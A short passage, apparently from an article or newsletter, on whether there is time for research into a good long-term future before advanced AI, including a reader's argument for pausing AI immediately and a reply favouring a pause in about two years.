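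Lack of time may be the biggest obstacle. AI safety took many years to become a field, and Forethought says comparable work on flourishing looks better if AGI is at least three years away. The AI Futures Project's November forecast leaves much less time than that.

Many chances to improve the future arise early in the transition to advanced AI, so a reader of *Better Futures* argued on the discussion thread for pausing AI immediately. A pause would give researchers time to work out how AI systems should reason about moral questions before companies build the first human-level ones. The reply was that an international pause in two years might be about ten times as useful, because AI could help with the research by then, but that arguing over the date might make any pause less likely.
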